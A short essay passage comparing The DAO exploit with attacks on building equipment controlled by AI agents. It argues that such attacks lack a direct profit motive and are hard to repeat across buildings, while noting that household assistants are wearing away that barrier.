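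The comparison with The DAO is weakest on motive and repetition. Anyone who found the fund's flaw could use it to take money, and the same method worked for every attacker. An attacker earns nothing just by starting a stranger's boiler, and would need another motive, such as burglary, extortion or sabotage. Buildings also differ so much in their equipment and records that engineers often must adapt software to each one. This makes AI agents harder to install, and probably makes it harder to attack many buildings in the same way. Household assistants are removing that obstacle because they are designed to work with everyone's devices.
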